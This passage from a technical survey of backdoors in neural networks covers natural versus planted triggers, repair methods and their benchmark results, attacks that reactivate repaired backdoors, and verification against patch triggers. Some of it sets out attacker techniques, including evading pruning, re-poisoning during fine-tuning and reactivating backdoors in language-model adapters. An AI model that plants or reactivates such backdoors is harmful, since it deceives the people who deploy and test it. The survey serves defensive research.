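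The second term is meant to make the attack use the backdoor, and it did bring the features closer to d. However, moving along d also strongly raises the target class's score in the last layer, so any successful attack on that class would tend to move the features that way. A stronger test would find one pattern that works across many images after repair, then show that the same search fails on clean networks. Abad and colleagues leave such universal patterns to future work. For fixed patches on unrepaired networks, the experiments by Qiao and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues are better evidence that alternative triggers exist.

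### A trigger as a feature of the data

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, question whether planted triggers differ in kind from natural ones. They pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet's training set, and the results were still plausible pictures of cats with correct labels. The trained network then tended to classify other images as cats when they contained a hat. If a photographer had honestly collected the same pictures, the training set and the network would have been identical, so examining them could not reveal whether there was an attacker.

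An attacker may not have to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet photograph can make an ordinary network classify it as "tennis ball", and adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 image makes a "deer" classification more likely. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence has to assume something about the data or the attack. Neural Cleanse, for example, assumes that the trigger is small, but a trigger such as a hat can be large.

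Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature here is any property an image either has or lacks, such as containing a hat or a white square. Let g(k) be the network's average performance on images with the feature when exactly k training images have it. Performance means how well the network predicts the labels in the training set, including the attacker's false ones. The feature's strength is the effect of one more example:

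s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

Suppose that with 10 stamped digits in the training set, the network classifies 40% of other stamped digits as 7, and with 11 it classifies 44% as 7. The white square's strength at 10 is then four percentage points. For a common feature such as a curved stroke, one more example makes almost no difference. The assumption concerns only the trigger and features that occur in the same number of images. It requires the trigger to be stronger than all of those features by some margin when training uses a given fraction of those images.

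The assumption that the planted trigger is the strongest feature rests on what an attack must achieve. A network trained without the poisoned images should seldom give triggered inputs the attacker's label, while one trained on all of them should nearly always do so. The attack's success rate must therefore rise steeply at some point as poisoned images are added. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to ignore it in favour of the planted one.

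To test the assumption, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 networks on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10 training set for each of eight attacks. For seven attacks, their estimate of the trigger's strength separated poisoned from clean images with an AUC of at least 0.97. For the eighth, the AUC was 0.61, because half of the poisoned images were enough for the attack to reach full strength, so adding another made no difference. Training on 30% of the data instead raised the AUC to 0.99.

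One defence removes the most suspicious 10% of training images and retrains the network, without requiring the defender to know which images are poisoned. For one attack, this raised accuracy on triggered images from 19.9% to 85.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1%. The method needs the training set, and it does not show that an attacker planted the feature it removes, since it would also remove a natural feature if that were the strongest.

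### When it matters who made the weakness

Tao and colleagues argue that a defender should not care where a trigger came from. They compare backdoors to software vulnerabilities, which are dangerous whether a programmer added them deliberately or by mistake. Their definition, which does not mention an attacker, says a model has a backdoor vulnerability if it is accurate on ordinary inputs but one fixed transformation makes it assign most images of a class to the wrong class without changing what a person sees in them. Reese and colleagues agree that natural trojans are potentially exploitable.

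This is convincing as far as safety is concerned. A patch that makes a car misread stop signs is equally dangerous whether it exploits a planted backdoor or a natural weakness, provided it still works when its pixel values are rounded to those an image file can store and when it is printed. Planting a trigger does give the attacker more choice, because they can pick a target class and an inconspicuous object such as a pair of sunglasses. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) points out that anyone may be able to exploit a natural weakness, while the backdoors it constructs require a secret key. Sun and colleagues' alternative triggers show that ordinary patch backdoors do not give the attacker this exclusivity.

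Intent matters more if a buyer wants to hold the supplier responsible. The buyer can test the reconstructed trigger on a network that someone else trained for the same task. In Abad and colleagues' experiments, the planted triggers did no better than chance on clean networks. But Tao and colleagues optimised natural triggers on three CIFAR-10 networks, and most of them succeeded more than 70% of the time on other networks. A trigger that works only on the supplier's model is therefore more suspicious. However, a trigger optimised on a single clean network may also transfer poorly, and an attacker who uses something like a hat as the trigger can choose a pattern that also works on other networks. Records of the training data and process would be stronger evidence.

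Whether an alarm counts as false also depends on whether an attacker planted the trigger. TrojAI's scoring always counted flagging a clean model as an error, even if the detector had found a patch that worked on most images. A company deciding whether to deploy the model would want to know about that patch. Published false-alarm rates therefore include alarms that reveal a real weakness, and a company can identify these only by testing the reconstructed trigger.

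The right remedy also depends on the cause. If a supplier planted the backdoor, the buyer should check the supplier's other models and can remove the problem by training a replacement on trusted data. If the weakness comes from the data itself, as the transfer between networks suggests it often does, a replacement trained on the same data will probably have it too. Tao and colleagues found that Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean images, hardly affected natural trojans, because these rely on features the network uses for ordinary images. Retraining one CIFAR-10 network against freshly generated patches worked better. It reduced the success rate of the best patch they could find from 95% to 27% and lowered clean accuracy by two percentage points.

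## Can a backdoored model be repaired?

A defender with only a few thousand clean images cannot train a good replacement from scratch, so repair methods adjust the weights of the backdoored model. Some train the model to give the right answer when the trigger is present, some delete the neurons that respond to it, and others retrain the whole network under a constraint that should weaken the backdoor.

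### Unlearning a recovered trigger

If trigger inversion has produced a working pattern, the defender can stamp it on clean images, keep their correct labels, and train on the stamped and unstamped images together. In the running example, a 3 with a white square in the corner keeps the label 3. This reverses the BadNets attack, which gave the same kind of image the label 7. The training minimises

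ℓ(f(x′), y) + ℓ(f(x), y),

where x is a clean image, x′ is the same image with the recovered trigger, and y is the correct class. The first term breaks the link between trigger and target class, and the second preserves clean accuracy.

The repair depends on how well the recovered pattern matches the real trigger. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested it with triggers from Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 networks. The repair reduced the success rate of a BadNets patch from 99.7% to 1.4% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points. It had no effect on SIG, a clean-label attack that lays a faint wave pattern over the whole image, and the trigger still worked 99.6% of the time.

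### Removing neurons

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) does not require the defender to recover the trigger. It is based on the observation that triggers often activate neurons that stay idle on clean images. The defender runs clean images through the network, records each neuron's average output in the last convolutional layer, and deletes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active. The defender stops when accuracy on clean images falls below a set limit.

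The first neurons removed respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so removing them changes nothing. The next ones respond only to the trigger, and removing them sharply lowers the attack success rate. In the three networks that Liu and colleagues tested, this drop came after they had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons. When they stopped at a four-point loss of clean accuracy, the success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% for a face-recognition backdoor, from 77% to 13% for a speech backdoor, and from 98% to 35% for a traffic-sign backdoor.

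An attacker who expects pruning can train the network so that clean and triggered images activate the same neurons. Liu and colleagues built such an attack, and it defeated pruning alone. Fine-tuning on clean images can change these shared neurons, but it doesn't change the weights of neurons that output zero on every clean image, because they have no effect on the training loss. Fine-Pruning therefore deletes the idle neurons first and then fine-tunes the rest. In the best case, it cut the attack's success rate to 0% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4%.

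Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) makes small changes to the neurons' weights, chosen to do as much damage as possible to predictions on clean images, and deletes the neurons that are most sensitive to them. The reasoning is that a neuron which pushes predictions strongly towards the target class needs only a slight boost to make the model assign clean images to that class as well. Such a neuron may also be active on clean images, in which case Fine-Pruning would keep it.

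### Learning from a teacher

Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) fine-tunes the suspect network, or student, with a second network, the teacher, as a guide. The defender usually makes the teacher by fine-tuning a copy of the suspect network on the clean set. The student then trains on the same images, with an extra penalty for differences between its attention maps and the teacher's. An attention map shows where in the image a layer responds most strongly. The penalty should weaken the trigger's effect because the teacher responds less strongly to the trigger than the original suspect network does.

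Distillation on clean images relies on the trigger being absent from them. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that violates this assumption. The attacker finds a pattern that already occurs in many ordinary images and changes only the labels of the training images that contain it. To use the backdoor, the attacker edits an image to include the pattern. Because clean images also contain the pattern, the student can learn the teacher's response to it. The attack succeeded more than 96% of the time after ordinary distillation on clean data.

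### I-BAU: searching and unlearning together

I-BAU combines the search for a trigger and its unlearning in one loop. Zhu and colleagues write the general objective of this family of methods in a form equivalent to

min over θ of { E[ℓ(f(x; θ), y)] + max over δ in S of E[ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y)] }.

Here θ is the network's weights, E is the average over the clean set, and S is the set of allowed changes to an image, such as all changes below a certain size. The inner step holds the weights fixed and searches for the change δ that causes the most errors. The outer step adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the images correctly with and without δ, and the two steps alternate.

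In the backdoored digit network, a bright corner is an easy way to cause many errors at once, so an early search may well find it. Once the network has learned to ignore that pattern, the next search has to find another. The defender never has to name a target class or decide whether a pattern is the real trigger. But the search also finds changes unrelated to the backdoor, and training against those can reduce accuracy on clean inputs.

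### What the methods need, and how they compare

Of these methods, only trigger unlearning needs the trigger to be recovered first. All of them need clean images, and recent comparisons usually give each method 5% of the training set, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) points out that a defender may not have such data. CLP, a pruning method, needs no clean images. It deletes the channels whose weights can amplify their input most. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the average attack success rate after CLP was still 55%, and clean accuracy fell from 90% to 70%.

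The table gives the paper's results for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training data. BI-BAU is the paper's own method. The averages cover eight attacks.

| Repair | Patch | Blended | Warp | SIG | Average success rate | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 89.9% |
| Trigger unlearning | 1.4% | 0% | 11.4% | 99.6% | 28.1% | 89.2% |
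| ANP | 0.2% | 4.3% | 0.4% | 12.0% | 15.3% | 85.8% |
| I-BAU | 1.5% | 46.4% | 2.8% | 93.6% | 33.8% | 86.8% |
| BI-BAU | 1.1% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 85.6% |

All four repairs worked against the patch trigger. ANP's average attack success rate is high mainly because Narcissus, another clean-label attack, still succeeded 97.5% of the time after repair. Clean-label attacks mix the trigger's features with those of the target class, so few neurons are used only by the backdoor.

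These figures do not reliably hold in other experiments. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, also tested ANP on ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data, and found that a blended trigger still worked 91% of the time, against 4.3% in the table. In the same tests, Fine-Pruning reduced the success rate of a warping trigger to 0.8% but left a BadNets patch at 100%. The patch also survived Fine-Pruning on traffic signs and on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Published results for a repair method are therefore a poor guide to its effect on a particular model.

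### Reconstructing the trigger's effect on the features

Iwahana and colleagues argue that pruning methods often delete the wrong neurons because the defender cannot measure how the trigger changes each neuron's output. Their method estimates this change in the features, the input to the last layer, without looking for a trigger in the image.

For each class k, it finds the smallest change s that makes the last layer assign every clean image to k. In the notation used earlier for the last layer, it minimises the length of s subject to

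(w_k − w_j) · (h(x) + s) ≥ 0

for every other class j and every clean image x, where h(x) is the image's features. The biases are left out. This is a convex problem, which means that a standard solver can find the best answer without getting stuck in a local minimum, as Neural Cleanse sometimes does. Only the hardest image for each class j matters, so a ten-class network has nine constraints.

Moving images into the backdoor's target class should take an unusually small change to their features, because poisoned training moves that class's boundary towards the other classes. The method measures how many standard deviations the size of each class's change lies from the mean. For a CIFAR-10 network with a patch backdoor, the target class was 2.35 standard deviations below the mean and the next lowest class was 0.44 below. In a clean network, the lowest class was 1.48 below, so a cut-off of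 2 separated the backdoored network from the clean one. The defender then fine-tunes the network to classify clean images correctly both with and without the target class's change added to their features.

Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, the new method reduced the average attack success rate from 99.7% to 2.4% and clean accuracy from 93.7% to 92.2%. The patch attack was the hardest to remove and still succeeded 10.9% of the time. On traffic signs, the average success rate also fell to 2.4%, with 6.8% for the patch. SAU, a later relative of I-BAU, left lower average success rates on both datasets but reduced clean accuracy more. The new method's first step has a weakness, because its cut-off depends on the dataset (3.5 for Tiny-ImageNet) and its test uses only the last layer and the features of clean images. An attacker who freezes a clean last layer, as in the attack on HTell, might be able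 to prevent the test from identifying the target class.

### Repair with a small adapter

*LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) uses low-rank adapters to find the target class and then repair the model. An adapter leaves a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. For a 512×512 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 8,192 trainable values instead of 262,144.

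The method, LoRAcle, finds the target class by training an adapter on examples of each class in turn and measuring the resulting weight change, ΔW = BA. A backdoored network already has a shortcut to the target class, so adapting it towards that class should take only a small change, in much the same direction as the existing weights. LoRAcle runs this procedure once with clean images and once with synthetic images generated from the model. The two runs agreed on a class for about 70% of backdoored models, and that class was the true target in 98% of those cases. When the runs disagree, LoRAcle treats several classes as possible targets.

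LoRAcle then runs a search like Neural Cleanse's for the chosen class. If the search returns a compact mask, it does ordinary trigger unlearning but trains only the adapter. If the mask is large and diffuse, it briefly fine-tunes on clean images instead.

Arazzi and Nocera compared the repairs on four datasets and four architectures, using patch, blend and warp triggers, and gave every method 5% of the training data. The figures below cover only models whose target class LoRAcle had identified correctly.

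| Repair | Average clean accuracy | Average success rate | Median success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRAcle | 78.2% | 19.9% | 9.7% |
| ANP | 76.9% | 32.2% | 9.3% |
| Fine-Pruning | 72.6% | 32.6% | 12.8% |
| NAD | 64.5% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| I-BAU | 54.6% | 8.3% | 5.6% |

LoRAcle's average and median differ because a minority of repairs failed badly. For patches on CIFAR-100, for example, the average attack success rate after repair was 46%. The attacks were also strong, with a fifth of the training images poisoned. With 1% poisoned, the classes that LoRAcle selected for repair included the true target in only 42% of CIFAR-10 models, compared with 96% when a fifth were poisoned.

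LoRAcle's main advantage is on models that never had a backdoor. It left 36 of 48 clean models unchanged and lowered the accuracy of the other 12 by an average of 2.7 points. NAD and I-BAU lowered the accuracy of clean CIFAR-10 models by 20 to 31 points on average. Most downloads are presumably clean, so a loss that large would be much more than the backdoors justify for a buyer who repairs every download as a precaution.

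Arazzi and Nocera also trained backdoors to evade LoRAcle. With one trigger spread over the whole image, the backdoor's success rate swung between 0% and 100% from one round of repair training to the next. They report that at least one round always produced a good version of the model. A defender without the real trigger would have trouble telling which version that was.

### TrojAI's repair rounds

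TrojAI tested repair in its second phase. NIST gave each team's software a model, sometimes with a few example images, without saying whether the model had a backdoor. It then tested the returned model on clean and triggered images it had held back. NIST scored the results by fidelity, except that it scored clean models only on the share of accuracy they retained.

Reese and colleagues give these results for the image round of June 2024:

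| Method | Success rate afterwards | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejecting inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 |

The last entry is 0.97 in the paper's table but 0.94 in its text, and 0.94 also fits the other columns. The scores are consistent with an equal split between backdoored and clean models. With that split, a repair that left every model untouched would have scored 0.5, because it would get full marks on the clean half. Weight pruning scored barely above 0.5.

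PSMA, from SRI International, leaves the classifier's weights unchanged and runs a second network alongside it. The second network compares the classifier's internal activity on each input with its activity on 300 reference images, then either rejects the input or corrects the activity. The backdoor is still in the classifier and would work again if somebody used the classifier on its own. The SRI team had trained PSMA on 288 sign classifiers from round 11, with up to 20 triggered images from each backdoored one, so the result is little evidence of how well PSMA handles unfamiliar triggers.

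Other teams changed the weights. SEAM trains the network on randomly labelled clean images until it can no longer do its ordinary task or respond to the trigger, then retrains it on the ordinary task with a small, correctly labelled set. ETF-FT replaces the last layer with a fixed, symmetrical set of weights and fine-tunes the remaining layers to fit. Reese and colleagues call both promising. Language models were harder to repair. On the leaderboard from late 2024, which used a general knowledge test in place of accuracy, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52 and left triggers working 66% of the time.

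Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance is an unsolved problem. Repair methods reduce the threat, but a defender cannot be certain that none of the backdoor remains.

### What a low success rate leaves open

Nearly all these results measure the success rate of the planted trigger, so the defender may have removed the network's response to that pattern and little else. In an example with invented figures, the defender trains the digit network to ignore a square of nine white pixels in the corner, then tests it on 900 digits that are not 7s, using both the original trigger and a variant with a black centre.

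| Pattern | Classified as 7 before repair | After repair | In a clean network |
|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 891 (99%) | 18 (2%) | 9 (1%) |
| Square with black centre | 855 (95%) | 540 (60%) | 9 (1%) |

If clean accuracy fell from 99% to 98%, the repair has a fidelity of 0.97 on the planted trigger but 0.36 on the variant. The network has learned an exception for nine white pixels, but the neurons that respond to a bright corner still raise the score for class 7. The variant does not work on a clean network, so it is not an ordinary adversarial pattern, and the weakness must be left over from the backdoor.

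An attacker can search for such variants. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, look for a single tiny change to the original trigger that makes it work again on a repaired model across all images. The attacker can find this change by querying the model or by practising on other models the attacker has repaired. The paper also compares how the backdoor-related neurons respond to triggered images before and after repair, on a scale where the backdoored model scores 1 and a clean model 0. Many repaired models still scored high, even though the original trigger almost never worked on them.

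### Reactivating the backdoor by fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune a model after repairing it, and an attacker may be able to slip a few triggered images into the new training data. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this scenario by training repaired models for five epochs, or passes through the data, on 1,000 images. Most of the images were clean, and the number of triggered images was less than 1% of the number used to plant the backdoor.

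The attack's success rate rose to an average of about 82% for models repaired with ANP and 85% for those repaired with FST, a fine-tuning method. Clean models given the same training did not acquire the backdoor, so the repaired ones must have kept something that made it easy to relearn. Models that had unlearned the backdoor by training on the real trigger with correct labels also resisted relearning it. On one set of CIFAR-10 networks, the attack's average success rate against these models rose only from 1.3% to 2.2%.

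To see why, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored model W₀ and the repaired model W₁:

(1 − t) · W₀ + t · W₁.

When a repaired model was mixed with the backdoored one, the backdoor began to return once the backdoored model made up about half of the mixture after ordinary repairs, but more than 80% after repairs that used the real trigger. Ordinary repairs seem to stop as soon as the trigger fails, at a point where a little training restores the backdoor.

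The paper's remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), pushes the weights further from W₀. At each step, it moves temporarily from the current weights W towards W₀ and computes how training on correctly labelled images with reconstructed triggers would change the weights at that point. It then applies that change to W. In the paper's own tests on CIFAR-10, models repaired this way had average attack success rates below 5% after retraining.

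Zhu and colleagues' 2026 comparison was much less favourable to PAM. The table gives average success rates over ten attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Repair | After repair | After retraining on a few triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| BTI-DBF | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| ANP | 17.1% | 51.4% |
| SAU | 10.8% | 77.7% |
| PAM | 12.9% | 45.2% |
| BI-BAU | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Unlearning the real trigger | 0.4% | 10.0% |

SAU looked better than ANP after repair but did much worse after retraining, so results after repair are a poor guide to results after retraining. Zhu and colleagues attribute PAM's failures to the triggers it gets from BTI-DBF, which are poor for attacks that mix clean and backdoor features. This cannot be the whole explanation, because an ordinary BadNets patch also went from 0% to 58% after PAM, compared with 1% to 4% in one of Min and colleagues' tests.

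BI-BAU looks for image changes that move the features in the direction of the backdoor while keeping the image's ordinary content, then trains the network to classify the changed images correctly. It worked nearly as well as unlearning with the real trigger, but lowered clean accuracy by six points. Even unlearning with the real trigger did not protect the network completely. For an attack that uses reflections as triggers, the success rate rose from 2.6% to 70.8% after retraining. This suggests that a network can sometimes learn such a trigger afresh from very few images, so for that attack the test cannot distinguish a surviving backdoor from a new one.

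A few poisoned examples can also restore a repaired backdoor in other kinds of model. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), 50 poisoned examples restored high attack success rates in image-describing models that had been repaired with Fine-Pruning or CLP. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) reports that the attack success rate of a repaired language-model adapter rose from 0% to 100% after one pass over five poisoned examples, while the original model, without the adapter, stayed at 0%.

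An attacker who cannot influence later training can try to get the same effect by changing the input. Min and colleagues trained a small network to add faint, image-specific changes to triggered images, to make the repaired model respond as the retrained one does. This raised the attack's success rate by about 66 percentage points on average. Their first version also fooled clean models, as any adversarial attack might, so they added a penalty for that. The final version worked on triggered images in repaired models but not on clean images or clean models. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) ran a similar test on its own repair method, using traffic signs, and the reactivated backdoor's success rate stayed below 50% in only half of the cases.

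## Can a network be proved free of patch triggers?

To rule out every patch, and not only the planted trigger, the defender has to prove something about the whole trigger family.

### One patch for many images

Write x[S, r, c] for the image x after the pattern S has replaced the pixels at row r and column c. For a target class t and a success rate θ, the statement to prove is:

for every pattern S and every position (r, c), the share of images x with f(x[S, r, c]) = t is below θ.

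Here f is the network, and none of the images belong to class t. A defender who does not know the target class has to prove this for every class.

Most research on verifying neural networks deals with a different property, per-image robustness, which requires the network to classify a single image correctly for every patch pattern at every position. An attacker trying to break per-image robustness may choose a new patch for each image, whereas a patch trigger has to be the same patch every time.

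Proofs about individual images can still rule out a trigger. An image is resistant if no patch in the family makes the network assign it to class t. If more than 1 − θ of the images are resistant, no patch can reach the success rate θ. For example, with 900 digits that are not 7s and θ at 90%, the defender needs to prove resistance for only 91. A patch can then succeed on at most 809 digits, or 89.9%. The same argument works for a classifier protected by masking, whose guarantees also cover one image at a time.

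A network can be free of effective triggers even when every image is vulnerable to some patch. Suppose each of the 900 digit images has its own patch that makes the network classify it as a 7, and no patch works on two images. The best trigger then has a success rate of 1 in 900. To prove this network safe, a verifier must use the fact that a trigger puts the same patch on every image.

### VPN: searching with a solver

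*VPN* (Sun, Usman and colleagues, 2022) showed how to look for triggers with existing verification software. The algorithm takes one test image at a time. For each position and target class, it treats the patch's pixels as unknowns and has a solver look for values that produce the target class. If the solver finds some, the algorithm stamps that pattern on the other test images and counts how many the network assigns to the target class. If there are too few, it excludes only that pattern and runs the solver again.

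If an attack may miss at most k of the test images, a successful trigger must work on at least one of any k + 1 images, so VPN can stop once it has searched k + 1 images without success. This reasoning is correct if each search is exhaustive. But ruling out a patch's possible patterns one by one could take too long, so VPN has a time limit. As published, the algorithm treats a search that runs out of time like one that has ruled out every pattern, so a "poisoning free" verdict that relies on a timed-out search is not a proof.

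The experiments found triggers but did not prove that any network was free of them. The search used 16 images of digits and stopped at the first patch that worked on any one of them. On two small backdoored networks, it found patches that worked on 94.7% to 96.7% of test images. The same patches worked 40% to 81% of the time on two larger networks trained to have the same backdoor. For traffic signs, the solver took 85 minutes to find a patch that worked on just over 30% of images, and this patch worked on 60% in a larger network. A defender can therefore search a small network for patches and try them on a larger one, but a proof about the small network does not apply to the larger one.

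VPN also found a patch that made a clean network label 57.3% of digits as 2. The patch had a 68.2% success rate on a second clean network.

### One unknown patch, several images

Pham and Sun avoid excluding patterns one by one. Their procedure takes K images and tries to prove that no patch sends all of them to the target class. For one position and one target class, say 7, it works as follows:

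1. It treats the nine patch pixels as unknowns between 0 and 1 and keeps the other 775 pixels of each image fixed. The nine unknowns are the same for all K images.
2. For each image, it computes bounds on every neuron and on every class score.
3. If, on any image, the highest possible score for 7 is no higher than the lowest possible score for another class, no patch at this position can work on all K images. The procedure moves on to the next position.
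4. Otherwise, it combines the constraints from all K images and passes them to a solver. If they have no solution, it has ruled out this position too.
5. If the solver may have found a solution, the procedure tests it on the real network. If that patch fails, it searches for a better one by reducing the amount by which 7 falls short of the best other class, added up over the images.

The shared unknowns matter in the fourth step. Suppose the network classifies one digit as a 7 only if the patch's first pixel is above 0.6, and another only if it is below 0.4. Each digit is vulnerable on its own, but the constraints contradict each other, so no single patch works on both.

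The bounds come from DeepPoly, a method that replaces each neuron's behaviour with a simpler approximation. Many neurons use a function called ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so its graph bends at 0. If the input can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, DeepPoly encloses the graph between two straight lines, and the upper line runs from 0 at input −1 to 1 at input 1. At input 0, the true output is 0, but the lines allow anything up to 0.5.

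Such errors accumulate from layer to layer and can make a harmless network look vulnerable. They cannot hide a working patch, because the enclosure always contains the true values. The procedure returns SAFE for the K images if it rules out all 676 positions.

### From five images to a success rate

Even a backdoored network can pass this check. A trigger with a success rate of 90% works on five random images together with a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59%. In the other 41% of cases it fails on at least one, and the procedure may return SAFE. In general, a network with a trigger that reaches θ can return SAFE with a probability of at most

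1 − θ^K.

Pham and Sun therefore repeat the check on many random sets of images. If far more than 41% of these checks return SAFE, a trigger with a 90% success rate is very unlikely to exist.

They decide when to stop with the sequential probability ratio test, a standard method that updates the evidence after every round. It compares two values for the true share of SAFE rounds, p₀ = 0.4195 and p₁ = 0.3995, which lie 0.01 above and below 1 − 0.9⁵. After n rounds, z of them SAFE, the test computes

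(p₁/p₀)^z · ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))^(n − z).

The network passes when this ratio falls to β/(1 − α), where α and β are the accepted probabilities of the two possible errors. Both are 0.01, so the limit is 0.01/0.99, or 0.0101.

Each SAFE round multiplies the ratio by 0.3995/0.4195, or about 0.952. If every round is SAFE, the number of rounds needed is

n ≥ ln(0.0101) / ln(0.3995/0.4195) ≈ 4.595 / 0.0488 ≈ 94.1,

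which means 95 rounds. Pham and Sun report exactly this number for target class 0 on a small network. A round that does not return SAFE raises the ratio by about 3.4%, which cancels roughly 0.7 SAFE rounds. Target class 2 took 188 rounds on the same network, and by this formula 55 of them must have failed to return SAFE.

The number is high because the test has to separate two values that are only 0.02 apart. A defender could instead run six rounds and accept the network only if all six return SAFE. A network with a 90% trigger would pass with probability at most 0.41⁶, or about 0.5%. But this rule would usually have rejected the network for target class 2, where nearly a third of rounds did not return SAFE.

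Because of the small gap between p₀ and p₁, the 1% error limit applies only to networks whose share of SAFE rounds is at most p₁, which corresponds to triggers that succeed at least 90.3% of the time. If a trigger succeeds exactly 90% of the time, the test could in the worst case pass the network about half the time.

### What Pham and Sun verified

In their first experiment, Pham and Sun ran a single round with the first 100 MNIST test images on 51 networks trained on clean data. Most of the networks had three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons, three were small convolutional networks, and the largest fully connected network had 1,024 neurons per layer. Each network had ten target classes, which made 510 tasks. The procedure verified 455 of them (89%), including every target class for the six larger networks. Among the small networks, those with the tanh activation function, a smooth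 alternative to ReLU, failed most often, probably because DeepPoly's bounds on tanh are looser.

These 455 results rule out only a patch that works on every one of the roughly 90 images left after removing misclassified digits and digits of the target class. A trigger that succeeds 90% of the time would have a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of working on all 90, so a badly backdoored network would probably also pass.

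The second experiment used the repeated test, which does limit the success rate. Pham and Sun ran it on six small networks for every target class, with K at 5 or 10 and θ at 80% or 90%, making 240 tasks in all. They allowed two hours per task for networks with three hidden layers and ten hours for those with five. The table shows how the settings affect the number of rounds and the running time. The rounds are calculated from the formula above with the same error parameters, and the times are averages over the ten target classes.

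| K | θ | Largest share of SAFE rounds with a trigger | Rounds needed if all are SAFE | ReLU, 3 layers of 10 | ReLU, 5 layers of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 41% | 95 | 32 min | 5.7 h |
| 10 | 90% | 65% | 150 | 47 min | 8.2 h |
| 5 | 80% | 67% | 155 | 56 min | 9.2 h |
| 10 | 80% | 89% | 206 | 69 min | 10 h (limit) |

Pham and Sun verified 39 of the 40 tasks on networks with ReLU or sigmoid activations when K was 5 and θ was 90%. Many tasks timed out when θ was 80%, which would give a stronger guarantee. A larger K makes each round easier to pass, because few patches work on ten images at once, but it also raises the threshold that the share of SAFE rounds must exceed. For the larger tanh network, every task reached the ten-hour limit in all four settings.

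For the smaller tanh network, the procedure found patches that sent at least 80% of images to class 2 or class 5, although nobody had planted a backdoor. Pham and Sun suggest that these patches are related to universal perturbations.

Pham and Sun also trained 45 networks on data in which a fifth of the images carried a white 3×3 square. The procedure recovered the exact square in 33 of them, in 50 seconds on average. In the other 12, the attack had failed, either because the network assigned every image to the target class or because the square worked less than 80% of the time. But the search used only images on which the planted square was known to work. A defender could not select images this way, and a random set would often include some on which the square fails.

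### Small changes shared by all images

*Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) studies universal perturbations, in which the same change δ is applied to every input and can alter any pixel by at most ε.

For each image and each wrong class, their method computes how far the correct class's score is guaranteed to stay ahead. This guarantee has the form

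margin ≥ a · δ + b,

where a and b depend on the image and the class. Suppose δ is a single number between −1 and 1, and the lower bounds for two images are 0.5 + δ and 0.5 − δ. Checked separately, each bound can fall to −0.5, so the method could certify neither image. But δ cannot be below −0.5 and above 0.5 at once, so the network always classifies at least one of the two correctly.

To apply this to a whole batch, Zeng and colleagues solve a mixed-integer linear program (an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers) to find the δ that leaves the fewest images certified. The number of whole-number unknowns depends on the number of images and classes but not on the size of the network, which keeps the problem manageable.

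On one MNIST network, checking each image separately guaranteed 69.0% accuracy against pixel changes of up to 6 on the 0–255 scale, and the shared method guaranteed 78.7%. On a CIFAR-10 network, the figures were 51.0% and 54.7% for changes of up to 1, and both fell to zero for changes of up to 3.

Zeng and colleagues also extend the guarantee from a batch to all images from the same source. The perturbation that does the most damage over all such images does not depend on which images the defender draws, so its effect on a random batch is usually close to its effect overall. The program finds the worst perturbation for the batch, which does at least as much damage there as the overall worst one. Subtracting an allowance from the batch result therefore gives a lower limit on accuracy over all the images under any perturbation, with a stated confidence. At 90% confidence, their formula gives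 an allowance of 11.5 percentage points for 100 images and 3.5 points for 1,000. For the MNIST network above, 1,000 images gave a guaranteed accuracy of 84.73%.

The method can reveal some faint triggers. When Zeng and colleagues planted a blended trigger with a maximum change of 5, the backdoored network's certified accuracy dropped sharply before ε reached 5, while a clean network's did not. But a white square can turn a black pixel fully white, so ε must cover the whole pixel range to include it, which also lets the attacker repaint the entire image. The certificates for clean and backdoored networks then looked the same. The researchers could still identify the target class of a patch attack by adversarially training a new network on the poisoned data, but the buyer of a finished model does not have that data.

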